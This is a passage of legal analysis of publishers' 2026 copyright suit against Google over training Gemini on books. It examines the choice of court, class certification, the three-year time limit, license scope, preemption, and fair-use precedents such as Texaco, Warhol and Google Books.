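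An older ruling, *A.V. v. iParadigms*, is more useful on fair use, although it did not involve generative AI. Schools required students to submit essays through Turnitin, a plagiarism-checking service that keeps essays to compare with later ones. Some students wrote on their work that they did not consent to its being archived. In 2009, the Fourth Circuit held that keeping the essays was fair use despite their objections.

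That decision shows that an owner can hand over a work, object to a particular use of it and still lose. But Turnitin had not hidden the archive from the students, the archive was part of the service to which they submitted their essays, and the plagiarism checker did not write essays that could compete with theirs. A developer that secretly moved a novel from a store to a training corpus would have a harder case on all three points.

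In the best-known New York ruling on AI and books, Judge Sidney Stein refused in October 2025 to dismiss authors' claims that ChatGPT's detailed summaries of their novels infringed copyright, but he left fair use for later. Williams (2026) reports in *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* that, as of November 5, 2026, US courts had still not settled whether AI companies may train on copyrighted work at all.

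## From the California case to the New York suit, 2023 to December 2026

The publishers sued in New York after trying to join the authors' and artists' case in California, which was then in its third year. Google now wants the California court to hear both cases. The choice of court determines which precedents apply to the publishers' suit, and the history of the California case affects how much of Google's early copying the publishers can still sue over.

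### The California case before the publishers arrived

Writers filed the California case on July 11, 2023, and the court later combined it with a suit that visual artists brought in April 2024. In the first complaint, the plaintiffs proposed a class of everyone in the United States who owned a US copyright in any work Google had used as training data for its products. If Google had trained on their books, Hachette and Cengage belonged to that proposed class from the start.

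On September 11, 2025, Judge Eumi Lee dismissed the claims about ten AI models other than Gemini and all claims against Google's parent company, Alphabet, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google Wins Partial Victory in AI Training Copyright Lawsuit* (2025). She also refused to let the plaintiffs revise their complaint again, writing that the pleadings "must be settled now". Magistrate Judge Susan van Keulen ruled that works Google had acquired but not used for training were outside the case. The authors and artists did not challenge that ruling, so a claim like Count I, which does not depend on training, fell outside their suit.

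In mid-October 2025 the plaintiffs asked Lee to certify their classes. Google opposed the request on November 20 and asked her to strike the class allegations. Bloomberg Law's *Google Asks to Strike Class Allegations from AI Copyright Suit* (2025) reports that Google called the certification motion "class-litigation-by-ambush" because they had proposed two classes and three subclasses that were not in their complaint. Lee heard argument on the classes in February 2026 and had not ruled as of October.

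### The attempt to join

Hachette and Cengage asked to join on January 15, 2026, about two weeks after the two sides finished their written arguments on the classes. Maria Pallante, the head of the Association of American Publishers, told Publishers Weekly that publishers were "uniquely positioned" to address many of the questions before the court.

Google (2026) replied that the publishers had known about the case since at least March 2025, when it subpoenaed Hachette over books by one of the plaintiffs, Steven Almond. It argued that they had no right to "hijack" the case on the eve of the class hearing, and that "they can file their own case" if they want to present their own evidence. In the Association of American Publishers' *Reply ISO Motion to Intervene* (2026), the publishers answered that the proposed class definitions had only recently become available.

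Lee was skeptical at the February 20 hearing. When the publishers' lawyer acknowledged that the case "probably isn't the lane for publishers" if she refused to certify a class, she said they seemed to be "hedging [their] bets again". She never ruled on their request to join the case. Almost five months later, they sued in New York and asked to withdraw it. Lee allowed the withdrawal in August and refused to make them pay Google's legal costs, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Lee denies attorneys' fee to Google after Cengage, Hachette withdraw motion* (2026). But she criticized them for suing "3,000 miles away", which she said would "surely duplicate efforts and waste judicial and party resources".

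The second suit was predictable, because Lee had earlier refused to let Concord Music Group add a claim about pirate libraries to its case against Anthropic, and Concord had then brought the claim in a new suit. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Google opposes Cengage Learning and Hachette Book Group's attempt to intervene late* (2026) cited that episode in January and noted that the publishers could also file a new suit. According to Google, some of the publishers' lawyers had also worked on the Concord case.

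### Whether the limited-purpose claim was new

Much of the July complaint comes from the pleading that Hachette and Cengage had proposed in January. The passage about Gemini writing a 100-page murder mystery in 20 minutes for $0.39, for example, is almost the same in both. The July complaint lists 17 works, up from ten in January, mainly because Elsevier and Turow joined the suit.

The publishers also alleged in their January pleading that Google could infringe without training. Google objected that they were alleging infringement by mere "downloading" and "sourcing", even of works it had never used to train a model. But those words fit books taken from pirate sites better than ebooks Google already had in its store. *Hachette, Cengage Move to Join Google AI Training Lawsuit*, from the aggregator Particle.news, lists pirate sites and paywalled pages as the sources the publishers named. It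 does not mention Google's own services, though such a short summary could have left them out.

Google did not mention Google Books, Google Play Books or Google Scholar either when it listed what was new in the January pleading. If the publishers had already made the limited-purpose claim, Google would have had good reason to mention these services, because its contracts with the publishers would have supported its argument that licensing differs from one owner to the next. The claim was therefore probably new in July, at least as a separate count. Nikolaides, writing for Google in August, said that the New York plaintiffs "feature information about Google Books" from the evidence gathered in California. This supports the view that the internal documents came from the California case, and suggests that the publishers added the claim after learning what they contained.

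### The fight over transfer

The New York suit was the second AI copyright suit against Google in two days, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Hachette Book Group v. Google*. In its July 14 filing in California, Google accused the publishers of "gamesmanship" for starting a competing class action. On August 4, it wrote to Judge Preska about its plan to seek a transfer to the Northern District of California.

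A judge considering a transfer first asks whether the plaintiffs could have sued in the other court, then weighs convenience and fairness. Loeb & Loeb's *Dow Jones and Company, Inc. v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (2025) describes how a New York judge applied this test to a suit against an AI search company and declined to send it to California. Google also relies on the first-filed rule, a presumption that the court with the earlier of two overlapping federal suits should hear both.

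The publishers' best arguments are about New York's connection to the case. Hachette and Elsevier have their headquarters there, and the Google Books litigation took place there. The plaintiffs also say that Google has about 14,000 employees in three Manhattan offices, including senior AI researchers, and that it filed a case about Gemini in the same court a month earlier. Google answers that the people who trained the models and the records of that work are in California. It adds that three of the five plaintiffs are based outside New York: Cengage in Kentucky, and Turow and his company in Florida.

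Both sides have changed their positions. In January, Hachette and Cengage told Lee that a substantial part of the events had occurred in her district, and in July they said the same of New York. The law allows both claims, since a substantial part of the events can occur in more than one district, but the first makes it harder for the publishers to object to having the case in California. Google told Lee in January that the publishers' theories would be "a new case altogether" and would force it to restart its investigation from scratch. In August it told Preska that the case need not "begin anew", because the relevant evidence already existed in California.

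Google has the stronger argument for transfer. Its change of position is easier to defend than the publishers', because a claim can be too late to add to one case and still belong before the same judge. The publishers chose California first and left only after a discouraging hearing.

Preska heard argument on October 8, and the court's entry for that day records only that she reserved her decision. Google had asked to discuss a motion it planned to file, so she could still require a formal motion before ruling. As of early December, there were no reports of a decision on the transfer or of an answer by Google to the complaint.

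### The publishers' suit against Meta

The same publishers have already lost their choice of court in a similar suit. On May 5, 2026, Hachette, Cengage, Elsevier, Macmillan, McGraw Hill and Turow sued Meta and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, in the same New York court, according to Holland & Knight (2026). The first three counts of their complaint, Elsevier, Cengage, Hachette and others' *Class Action Complaint* (2026), follow the pattern of those against Google, except that the first concerns books Meta downloaded by BitTorrent rather than books Google held for other services.

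That suit moved to California in early fall, and the authors in a second New York case, *Hobbs v. Meta*, then agreed to move theirs too (PayAuthors, *Joint letter*, 2026). The publishers asked for Judge Chhabria, with Meta's agreement. On October 22 he ruled that their suit was related to *Kadrey*, and he has set the first Meta trial for May 3, 2027 (PayAuthors, *Judge Chhabria rules the publishers' transferred suit against Meta is related to*, 2026).

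Preska doesn't have to follow the Meta transfer, but it suggests that the Google suit, if transferred, would probably go to Lee, because the California district ordinarily assigns related cases to the judge with the earliest one. The publishers had good reason to want Chhabria, whose passage on market dilution they quote in their complaint against Google, but they have less reason to want Lee, who has already criticized them for suing elsewhere.

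### What the choice of court changes

In New York, Preska must follow Second Circuit precedent, including the 2015 ruling on Google Books. Another Second Circuit ruling, *American Geophysical Union v. Texaco* (1994), may help Elsevier. The court held that an oil company's photocopying of journal articles for a scientist's files was not fair use, partly because publishers had a workable system for licensing such copies. That reasoning would support a claim for lost licensing fees, a kind of claim that Alsup and Chhabria both rejected in California.

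A judge in California would follow the Ninth Circuit, which excused the copying of entire video-game programs in *Sega v. Accolade* (1992) because it was a necessary step toward making compatible games. Google could cite the ruling to argue that a court should judge a copy taken from the ebook store by the training it made possible.

On the scope of a license, however, California may be better for the publishers. Both appeals courts have decided whether an old license to use music on screen covered videocassettes. In *Cohen v. Paramount* (1988), the Ninth Circuit held that a television license did not cover them, since home video was not known when the parties signed it. In *Boosey & Hawkes v. Disney* (1998), the Second Circuit held that a 1939 license to use Stravinsky's *The Rite of Spring* in the film *Fantasia* was broad enough to cover them. It read the contract's words neutrally, without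 a presumption in favor of the copyright owner. That approach would suit Google better if its contracts contain broad language about processing text. The publishers could still object that people in 1939 could foresee watching films at home, while nobody selling ebooks in 2010 expected them to be used to train a model like Gemini.

Contracts could also determine where the case is heard. Nikolaides says the plaintiffs don't deny that some of them have contracts with Google that specify California courts for disputes, but he doesn't identify the plaintiffs or services involved. Such a clause might be in an advertising agreement that has nothing to do with supplying books.

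If the book agreements contain the clauses, the wording matters, because the Supreme Court held in *Atlantic Marine* (2013) that judges should enforce a valid clause in all but exceptional cases. A clause covering only disputes that "arise out of" an agreement might not cover the publishers' copyright claims. In *Phillips v. Audio Active* (2007), the Second Circuit held that such a clause required a musician to bring his contract claim in England, but it let him keep his copyright claims in New York because the contract mattered to those only as a possible defense. This may be another reason the publishers did not plead breach of contract. A clause covering any dispute "relating to" a Google service would be harder to avoid, since the publishers allege that Google exceeded the limits on those services.

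### A class defined by the absence of permission

The publishers propose to represent a class of owners of registered copyrights in books that have an ISBN and in journal articles that have a DOI or ISSN, the standard identifiers for articles and journals. Owners must have registered the work within three months of publication, or within five years of publication and before Google copied or distributed it. The class is not limited to people in the United States.

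The publishers' class definition covers only works that Google copied "without such owner's authorization". This sensibly excludes a publisher that sold Google a license for training, but the court can't tell who is in the class without deciding whether Google had permission. Suppose the court rules that the ebook store's 2019 terms allow training. Publishers that accepted those terms would never have been class members, so the ruling might not bind them, and they could raise the same argument in another court. Judges often reject definitions under which people either win or fall outside the class. The publishers' definition has only part of that flaw, because an owner who gave no permission could still lose on fair use.

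To recover money as a class, the publishers must also show that the questions common to all members outweigh the individual ones. They list five common questions, including whether Google copied the works and whether it did so willfully. They do not list permission separately, although members probably differ most on that point.

Google has already used this argument in California. In February, Lee considered whether grouping the owners' claims was practical, or even possible, given Google's many licenses, according to Bloomberg Law. Google made a related argument in October, when it opposed a request by seven textbook authors to join that case and lead a subclass. PayAuthors' *Both Google and the authors' and artists' lead counsel oppose textbook authors'* (2026) reports that Google said their points about textbooks showed that ownership, licensing and damages need proof for each work. The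 court is due to hear the textbook authors' request on January 6, 2027.

Differences between contracts probably would not defeat the New York class by themselves. A judge could interpret each version of Google's standard terms once and create a subclass for the publishers that accepted it. The largest publishers may have negotiated their own contracts, but one such contract can cover thousands of books. Library scans mostly avoid this problem because Google normally made them without an agreement with the copyright owner.

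Matching each book to the right contract would be harder, because the permission depends on which copy Google used. If Google has records of each training file's source, software could match most of the books. Without those records, the parties might have to argue about the books one at a time.

An author and a publisher can also both be class members for the same book. An author who transferred the copyright in return for royalties is still a "beneficial" owner, and may not have agreed to everything the publisher did. Google found that Hachette and Cengage were the registered owners of only four of the ten works they named in January, and that the registration for Mankiw's *Principles of Economics* lists Mankiw. The publishers say they acquired the other six by assignment, which is common in publishing, but each assignment is another document for a court to examine.

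A class for Count II would be easier to certify because it would resemble the class in *Bartz*, where no owner had licensed the pirate libraries. A judge could therefore allow a class for the web scrapes but not for the limited-purpose copies. The judge could also postpone the decision on certification. In 2013 the Second Circuit set aside the class in the original Google Books suit so that the trial judge could decide fair use first.

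### The three-year time limit

Copyright owners have three years to sue after a claim arises. The publishers filed on July 10, 2026, one day before the third anniversary of the California case, and the timing is unlikely to be a coincidence.

The three-year time limit runs separately for each act of copying, so it does not bar claims over anything Google copied after July 10, 2023. That should include most of the training for recent Gemini models. But the publishers allege that Google used the limited-purpose copies for "early iterations", and Google presented LaMDA in 2021 and PaLM in April 2022. The time limit is therefore a greater threat to Count I than to Count III, even though the publishers describe the copying in both counts as "ongoing".

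If Google argues that the publishers sued too late, they can answer that they did not know about the copying. Courts in both New York and California have generally counted the time limit from when the owner discovered the infringement or reasonably should have. Google disclosed in 2022 that it had trained PaLM on books, but not where it got them, and the publishers say it never told them about copying from its services. Even if a court decided that they should have known from news of the California case on the day it began, they would still have sued in time. Google can respond that different owners learned different things at different times, and it has already listed the time limit among its reasons for opposing a class in California.

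The other answer is that the California case paused the time limit for suing. Under *American Pipe* (1974), a proposed class action does this for the people it would cover. Google has insisted that the publishers were in the proposed California class from the outset, which helps the publishers' argument.

If Google copied one of Hachette's ebooks on March 1, 2022, and the clock started that day, the time to sue would ordinarily have run out on March 1, 2025, 16 months before the New York suit. If the clock stopped on July 11, 2023, Hachette would have had nearly 20 months left once it restarted. But the Supreme Court held in *China Agritech* (2018) that the pause does not allow a late class action. Hachette could use the pause to sue over its own ebook, but not to bring the same claim for thousands of other publishers. For them it would have to show that the clock started later, which is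 why filing before the anniversary mattered so much.

Even Hachette might not benefit from the pause for Count I. The pause applies to claims that the earlier plaintiffs raised, and van Keulen ruled that works Google had acquired but not trained on were not part of their case. Hachette could reply that moving a book out of the store was the first step in the training the earlier plaintiffs had sued over, but that would undercut its argument that the copying was a separate infringement. Google wants the case moved because all the claims come from the same training process, but it would have to stress how different the claims are to argue that the limitations period kept running.

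## What supply for a limited use does to a fair-use defense

If a judge reaches the merits of Count I, the terms on which a publisher supplied a book could determine whether Google needs a defense at all, since a use the publisher permitted is not an infringement. If Google does need a defense, the terms may also affect how the judge weighs the four fair-use factors, though probably less than the publishers suggest.

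### Who must prove what the license covered

In the Second Circuit, the defendant must prove that a license existed if the parties dispute that, but if they dispute only the license's scope, the copyright owner must prove that the copying fell outside it.

The Second Circuit followed this rule in *Bourne v. Walt Disney* (1995). Bourne, a music publisher, owned the copyrights to songs from *Snow White* and *Pinocchio*. Disney had permission to use the songs, and it later sold the films on videocassette and played the songs in television commercials. A jury decided for Disney on the videocassettes and for Bourne on the commercials, with damages of $420,000. Permission for one new use therefore doesn't imply permission for another, so proof that publishers agreed to full-text indexing would not settle whether they agreed to training.

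In *Sohm v. Scholastic* (2020), the Second Circuit kept the rule that required a photographer to show that a publisher had used his pictures in ways its license did not allow.

In Count I, the burden of proof would differ between Google services. Nobody disputes that publishers license ebooks to Google's store, so Hachette would have to prove that its contract did not cover training. That should be easy if the contract lists what Google may do. Google may have no signed agreements for Google Scholar. If so, it would have to prove that Elsevier's conduct amounted to permission. Google had no license from the owner for most library scans, so it would have to rely on fair use, which the defendant must prove.

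### When breaking a term is infringement

A licensee that breaks a term does not always infringe copyright. *Condition or Covenant* (2018), a post on the law blog Property, intangible, explains that courts distinguish conditions from covenants. A licensee that fails to meet a condition has no license for what it did, so the copying can be infringement. A covenant is a promise, and breaking it is only a breach of contract.

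The leading New York case is *Graham v. James* (1998). Larry James wrote a program that Richard Graham sold on CD-ROMs, and James complained that Graham had not paid him royalties or credited him. The Second Circuit presumed that the royalty and credit terms were promises and set aside the infringement judgment James had won. James also argued that the breach was serious enough to end the license. According to internetcases' *Retrospective*, the judges answered that a license does not end automatically, and that James needed to show he had canceled it within a reasonable time. A court could apply the same reasoning to a publisher that discovered the training and kept supplying ebooks.

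The publishers' position is better than James's if the license never covered training. If a contract lets Google only store, index, preview and sell a novel, the publisher can sue for infringement over a training copy without finding a clause that Google broke.

Suppose the contract lets Google use the novel in all its services, but a separate clause says Google will not train AI models on it. Google could argue that the license covers the copying and that the clause is only a covenant. The publisher whose contract bans AI training could then have a weaker copyright claim than the publisher whose contract never mentioned AI.

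A court would probably resist that result, because it would naturally read a ban on a kind of copying as a limit on the license. In *MDY v. Blizzard* (2010), the Ninth Circuit treated a rule against using automated players in the game *World of Warcraft* as a covenant. It added that breaking a license term is infringement only if the breach involves one of the owner's exclusive rights, which running an automated player did not. Training on a novel directly involves the reproduction right, so the publishers should be able to meet that requirement in California as well as New York.

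### Whether preemption explains the missing contract claim

The plaintiffs do not allege breach of contract, and federal law may be part of the reason. The Copyright Act overrides, or preempts, state-law claims that protect the same rights as copyright. Contract law is mostly state law, so a claim that Google broke a promise not to copy could fail.

Google won on this ground in the Second Circuit in *Genius Media Group Inc. v. Google LLC* (2022), usually called *ML Genius v. Google*. Genius runs a website where music fans transcribe song lyrics. It accused LyricFind of copying the transcriptions and licensing them to Google, which displayed them in search results. Genius did not own the lyrics, so it sued both companies for breaking its terms of service and for unfair competition.

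The first part of the judges' test was met because lyrics are a type of material that copyright covers. On the second part, the judges decided that Genius was asserting a right equivalent to one of a copyright owner's exclusive rights, since its complaint was about copying and reproduction. Genius objected that a contract binds only the people who agree to it, while copyright binds everyone, but the judges did not think this made the claim different in kind.

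Google could make the same argument about a promise not to copy ebooks for training. A claim for breach of that promise could still fail even if Google had signed a contract. The law firm Perkins Coie describes an earlier Second Circuit case in which a licensee allegedly modified software beyond what its license allowed. The court held that copyright law preempted the contract claim even though the two companies had dealt with each other directly.

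However, *ML Genius* is a summary order, which does not bind later courts, and the judges said they were not holding that every contract claim about copyrighted material fails. Perkins Coie calls their approach the minority one. *Contractual Control over Information Goods after ML Genius v. Google*, a guest post on Eric Goldman's blog, counts more than 300 federal opinions on the subject and says most courts take the other approach, which is friendlier to contract claims. According to Certpool, the Supreme Court asked for the government's views on the case and then declined to hear it.

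Preemption is therefore a good reason for a publisher suing in New York to leave out a contract claim, but there are others. Contract law offers no statutory damages, which are the main source of the large sums at stake. A contract claim would also draw attention to the differences between publishers' agreements, making a class harder to certify. And it would help Google describe the dispute as a matter of broken promises, which under *Graham* might not be infringement.

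The publishers could have tried a claim that depends on more than copying. The Second Circuit said that unfair-competition claims based on a breach of confidence or fiduciary duty can survive preemption. It also distinguished deceiving someone to obtain material from hiding how it was used afterward, and said that Genius had alleged only the hiding. Hachette Book Group and the other plaintiffs have a similar problem, because they accuse Google of secretly copying files it already had, not of lying to get them.

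The two doctrines could leave a publisher with no remedy. If a ban on training is only a covenant, *Graham* rules out an infringement claim, and if that covenant is only a promise not to copy, *ML Genius* may also rule out a contract claim. This gives a New York court a strong reason to treat such a ban as a limit on the license's scope.

In *Bowers v. Baystate* (2003), a federal appeals court held that copyright law did not preempt a software license that prohibited reverse engineering, even though fair use might have excused the copying. Under that reasoning, a company can give up fair use by contract, but the owner has to bring a contract claim to enforce the promise. Without such a claim, the publishers can use their agreements to show that Google had no license, but not to stop Google from pleading fair use.

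### Judging the copy by itself or as a step toward training

The publishers want a judge to consider the copying from Google's services separately from what Google did with the copies. Their best Supreme Court precedent is *Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith* (2023), which also involved a work supplied for a limited use.

In 1984, the photographer Lynn Goldsmith licensed a portrait of the musician Prince to *Vanity Fair* for $400, to be used as the reference for one illustration in one issue. The magazine hired Andy Warhol to make the illustration, and he made 15 more works from the photograph. When Prince died in 2016, Warhol's foundation licensed one of them to the magazine's parent company for $10,000. The Supreme Court ruled only on that 2016 license and did not decide whether Warhol had infringed by making the series. It held that Goldsmith's photograph and the licensed Warhol work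 served substantially the same purpose, as magazine portraits of Prince, and that the first fair-use factor favored Goldsmith.

The publishers can argue that a judge should examine the specific use the copyright owner complains about, and that the same copy may be fair for one purpose and unfair for another. Google's right to copy a novel for its store or search index therefore does little to settle whether it may copy the novel for Gemini.

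But a copy's purpose still matters under *Warhol*. The Court compared what each image was for, and its ruling against the foundation didn't rest on Warhol having gone beyond the one illustration that *Vanity Fair* had licensed. In the Meta case, Judge Chhabria of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California cited *Warhol* for the rule that different uses need separate consideration, but he still judged Meta's downloads by the training they were meant for.

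The publishers have a better precedent for separate treatment in *American Geophysical Union v. Texaco*, a 1994 Second Circuit case about photocopied journal articles. Texaco argued that the copies served scientific research. The judges found that one scientist, Donald Chickering, had copied eight articles from the *Journal of Catalysis* mainly to keep them within reach, and they judged the copies by that immediate purpose. A judge could similarly conclude that Google copied ebooks to build a collection of text and that building a collection is not transformative.

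Google would cite the 2015 book-search ruling, in which the same court judged the scans by the search tool they were made for. Judge Leval wrote that opinion and had also ruled against Texaco as the trial judge, so he evidently saw no conflict between the two rulings. They may be consistent because Chickering read his photocopies as he would have read the journal, while nobody at Google was reading the scans for their content.

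Google has the better argument if it copied the ebooks only to train on them. Count I can still be a separate claim because making the first copy is a separate act, but the purpose of that act would be training. Evidence of some other purpose would strengthen the publishers' case. If an employee copied the store's files into a general pool of data for unspecified future projects, *Texaco* and Judge Alsup's treatment of Anthropic's permanent library would both support their argument well.

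Intermediate cases are harder. If Google copied 100,000 ebooks, tested them on a small model and then dropped them because of legal risk, Chhabria's reasoning would probably protect it, but the publishers' theory would make it liable for every copy. A judge might hesitate to impose more liability for an abandoned experiment than for a finished model whose training was fair use.

### Whether bad faith counts

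The publishers say Google knew it lacked permission and copied the books anyway. The law on whether such conduct weakens a fair-use defense has moved in Google's favor.

In *Harper & Row v. Nation Enterprises* (1985), *The Nation* magazine obtained a leaked copy of President Gerald Ford's unpublished memoir and printed the most newsworthy parts. *Time*, which had agreed to pay for the first excerpts, then canceled the deal and withheld $12,500. The Supreme Court ruled against *The Nation*, observing that fair use presupposes good faith and fair dealing.

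The Second Circuit relied on this in *NXIVM v. Ross Institute* (2004), a case closer to the publishers' allegations. NXIVM sold self-improvement seminars and gave participants a course manual on condition that they keep it confidential. One participant gave it to Rick Ross, who ran websites about cults and published critical reports that quoted it. The judges held that knowing his access was unauthorized would count against Ross under the first factor. But they found that his use was probably fair, because he was criticizing the seminars and the quotations did not replace the manual.

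The Supreme Court cast doubt on the good-faith requirement in a case against Google, *Google v. Oracle* (2021). Google had copied about 11,500 lines of code from the Java programming platform to build Android, after talks about a license failed. The Court found the copying fair and said that skepticism about the role of bad faith was justified. It quoted a 1990 article by Leval, who argued that copyright is not a privilege for the well-behaved. Leval reasoned that a copier's morals are no evidence of whether the new work benefits the public.

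*Santos v. Kimmel* (Lohier, 2025) concerned a fair-use defense by someone who had obtained works under false pretenses. The television host Jimmy Kimmel used invented names to order personalized videos from George Santos, a former congressman, on the website Cameo. He then aired them to show what Santos would say for money. Santos accused him of bad faith and of breaking Cameo's terms of service. The Second Circuit noted that the Supreme Court had "distanced itself" from the good-faith requirement, and found the use fair whether or not bad faith mattered.

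Outright deception did not defeat Kimmel's fair-use defense, so quietly reusing an ebook file is unlikely to defeat Google's by itself. But Kimmel was mocking Santos, and the judges stressed that his broadcasts did not substitute for the originals. The publishers would say that Gemini does not comment on anything and competes with their books.

The copyright owners' alleged objections matter even less. In *Campbell v. Acuff-Rose* (1994), the rap group 2 Live Crew asked for permission to parody the song "Oh, Pretty Woman", was refused, and released the parody anyway. The Supreme Court said the refusal did not count against the group, because a fair use needs no permission. A publisher's instruction not to train on its ebooks can narrow a license, but if the training is otherwise a fair use, the instruction does not change that.

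Google's knowledge would matter more to damages, since the internal warnings about Google Play Books would be obvious evidence of willful infringement. Google could answer that a company can recognize a legal risk and still honestly believe its use is fair.

### Lost license fees

Apart from any moral question, Google's motive may also matter because the Court in *Harper & Row* asked whether the copier stood to profit "without paying the customary price". If Google used the store's files to avoid paying for training rights, the publishers would argue that they lost that payment. Whether such a loss counts is the main dispute under the fourth factor.

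In *Texaco*, the Second Circuit decided that lost licensing fees sometimes count against fair use. Publishers could already sell photocopying permission through the Copyright Clearance Center, which collects fees for them. The judges counted the lost fees because the market was "traditional, reasonable, or likely to be developed", and they considered copying less fair when there was an easy way to pay for it.

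In the Meta case, Chhabria accepted the objection that this reasoning is circular. Google (2026) defended a related point by its economist in the California case, Ryan Sullivan, who wrote that not buying a license for a fair use "would not cause harm, because no license fee would be owed".

Google's argument is also circular, because a judge who ignores the fee on the ground that the use is fair has assumed the answer, as has one who counts it on the ground that the use is unfair. The *Texaco* majority tried to avoid this circularity by treating an available license as one consideration that could never settle the question alone. That approach is workable, but it gives a judge little guidance on how much weight to give the fee.

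The Second Circuit later narrowed *Texaco*. In *Bill Graham Archives v. Dorling Kindersley* (2006), a publisher reproduced Grateful Dead concert posters at reduced size in an illustrated history of the band. The judges held that the posters' owner could not claim lost fees for a transformative use. In New York, the publishers' best market argument may therefore depend on persuading the judge that training is at most slightly transformative.

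Scholars disagree about whether training on copyrighted works is fair use. Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey argue in *Fair Learning* (2021) that copying should generally be fair when a machine uses a work to learn its unprotected parts, such as facts, ideas and the way language works. Nguyen and Porter argue that training is unlawful copying and that existing precedent undermines the fair-use defense. They start from Ninth Circuit software cases of the 1990s, in which judges treated loading a program into a computer's memory as making a copy. Those cases are good support for the claim that training makes copies, but weaker support for the claim that the copies are unfair. In the Meta case, a group of copyright professors made a different argument against fair use, that training a model on a book serves much the same purpose as a person reading one. Judge Chhabria disagreed, partly because a model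 learns statistical patterns and partly because anyone can use the finished tool.

Even if lost fees count, the publishers need to show a market for licensing books for AI training, and there clearly is one now. In November 2024, HarperCollins agreed to license some older nonfiction titles to an AI company, reportedly Microsoft, for $5,000 per title over three years, split equally between author and publisher. Informa, which owns the academic publisher Taylor & Francis, announced a deal with Microsoft that year initially worth more than $10 million. The plaintiffs also say that Google itself pays the Associated Press, Reddit and Shutterstock for training material.

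These deals have two weaknesses as evidence. First, they came after Google allegedly copied the store's ebooks for its early models. In 2021 hardly any market existed for book training rights, so the publishers would have to argue that one was already likely to develop. Second, the payments also cover more than legal permission. A developer may pay Reddit for a steady supply of new posts, or a publisher for clean files. Google already had clean files of the ebooks in its store, so the price of permission alone might be lower.

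Developers often argue that they could not realistically license millions of books, because the owners are scattered and some are impossible to find. This argument is much weaker for supplied ebooks. Google already had a contract, an account and a payment channel for every publisher in its store, so it could have sent them all an offer. It might still have had trouble getting complete rights, since Meta found that authors often controlled AI licensing.

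Publishers might also withdraw their books from services like Google's if supplying a file meant supplying training data, a risk that an internal Google document mentioned. This harm fits poorly under the fourth factor, because *Campbell* limits that factor to harm from substitution, and a publisher that withdraws a book chooses to lose the sales. The publishers could instead present it as a loss to the public, which the Supreme Court also considered in *Oracle*. But most publishers would probably ask for a clause against training before they gave up ebook sales or search traffic.

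*Hachette v. Internet Archive* (2024) helps the publishers on a different point. The Internet Archive, a nonprofit digital library, scanned printed books that it or its partner libraries owned, then lent the scans online. Hachette and three other publishers sued over 127 titles. The Second Circuit held that the lending was not fair use, because readers got the same books for the same purpose and libraries had less need to buy ebook licenses. Lawfully owning the paper copies did not excuse making digital ones. The court also required the Archive to disprove market harm once the publishers had identified a relevant market.

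But the Archive gave people whole books to read. On the third fair-use factor, the judges considered how much of a work the copier made available to the public. That approach favors Google as long as Gemini rarely reproduces long passages. The case shows that lawfully possessing a book is not enough to justify making a new digital copy, but it doesn't settle whether training a model justifies making one.

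### Four copies of the same novel

To see how supply for a limited use affects the defense, suppose a developer trains the same model on the same $15 novel and only the source of the copy changes.

| | Bought in print and scanned | Downloaded from a pirate site | Scanned from a library's copy | Supplied for sale as an ebook |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| License from the owner | None | None | Usually none | Yes, with disputed scope |
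| First factor: purpose | Training | Training | Training | Training |
| First factor: source | Lawful purchase | Unlawful source, which may count against the developer | Lawful loan; scanning for search was fair | Lawful supply; exceeding its terms may count against the developer |
| Second factor: type of work | Novel | Novel | Novel | Novel |
| Third factor: amount | Whole book | Whole book | Whole book | Whole book |
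| Fourth factor: lost sale | None | Up to one copy | Up to one copy | Up to one copy |
| Fourth factor: lost training fee | Same, if it counts | Same, if it counts | Same, if it counts | Same, if it counts |
| Fourth factor: competition from the model | Same | Same | Same | Same |

Most of the table is the same in every column. The novel is equally creative, the developer copies all of it, and the finished model competes with human authors to the same extent. The publisher also loses the same training fee, even when the developer bought the book. An argument based on lost fees therefore applies to all unlicensed training and is no stronger when the copies were supplied for a limited use.

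The lost sale depends on how the developer gets the book, but it is small. A developer that pirates the novel avoids paying $15, and one that buys it secondhand also pays the publisher nothing. For a million books, the lost sales would come to about $15 million, while licenses at the HarperCollins price would cost $5 billion. Almost all the money at stake in Count I is therefore in statutory damages or training fees, not in the price of the books.

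Google's lawful possession of the books helps it most when its conduct is compared with piracy. Taking files from its own store did not support a pirate site or require Google to get around a paywall. Loeb & Loeb's *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC* (2025) summarizes Judge Alsup's ruling, which refused to excuse Anthropic's pirated library but accepted its purchased one. The law professor Michael Carroll argued in a 2019 article that US law lets researchers run computational analysis on any material they have access to. If he is right, and if his argument extends to commercial AI training, it should easily cover a file in Google's own systems.

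Alsup's change-of-format reasoning helps Google less, because it covered books that Anthropic had bought and owned, while Google holds the store's ebooks to sell on publishers' terms. Google would have to justify an extra copy by the copy's purpose alone.

Unlike a library scan, a supplied ebook may give Google a license, but it also lets the publishers say that Google agreed to limits and ignored them. The best precedent for giving weight to those limits is a software case, *Wall Data v. Los Angeles County Sheriff's Department* (2006). The department bought 3,663 licenses for a program and installed it on 6,007 computers, though it limited simultaneous users to the licensed number. The Ninth Circuit rejected its fair-use defense, reasoning that a user who goes beyond the uses it bargained for affects the legitimate market, because it could have bargained for more. The publishers' complaint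 about Google fits that reasoning well.

The sheriff's department, however, used the extra copies for the same purpose as the copies Wall Data sold, so each one could replace a sale. Google's training copy did not replace an ebook on a reader's device. *Wall Data* would help the publishers greatly if a court treated training rights as another thing they sell, but very little if it treated training as a transformative use outside their market.

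If the judge decided that training on a scanned paperback was fair, the publishers would need to explain why the same training was unfair when the text came from an EPUB. Their most persuasive answer is that Google was already doing business with them and could easily have asked for permission. That might decide a close case, but under *Campbell* it is a weak reason to reject an otherwise strong defense.
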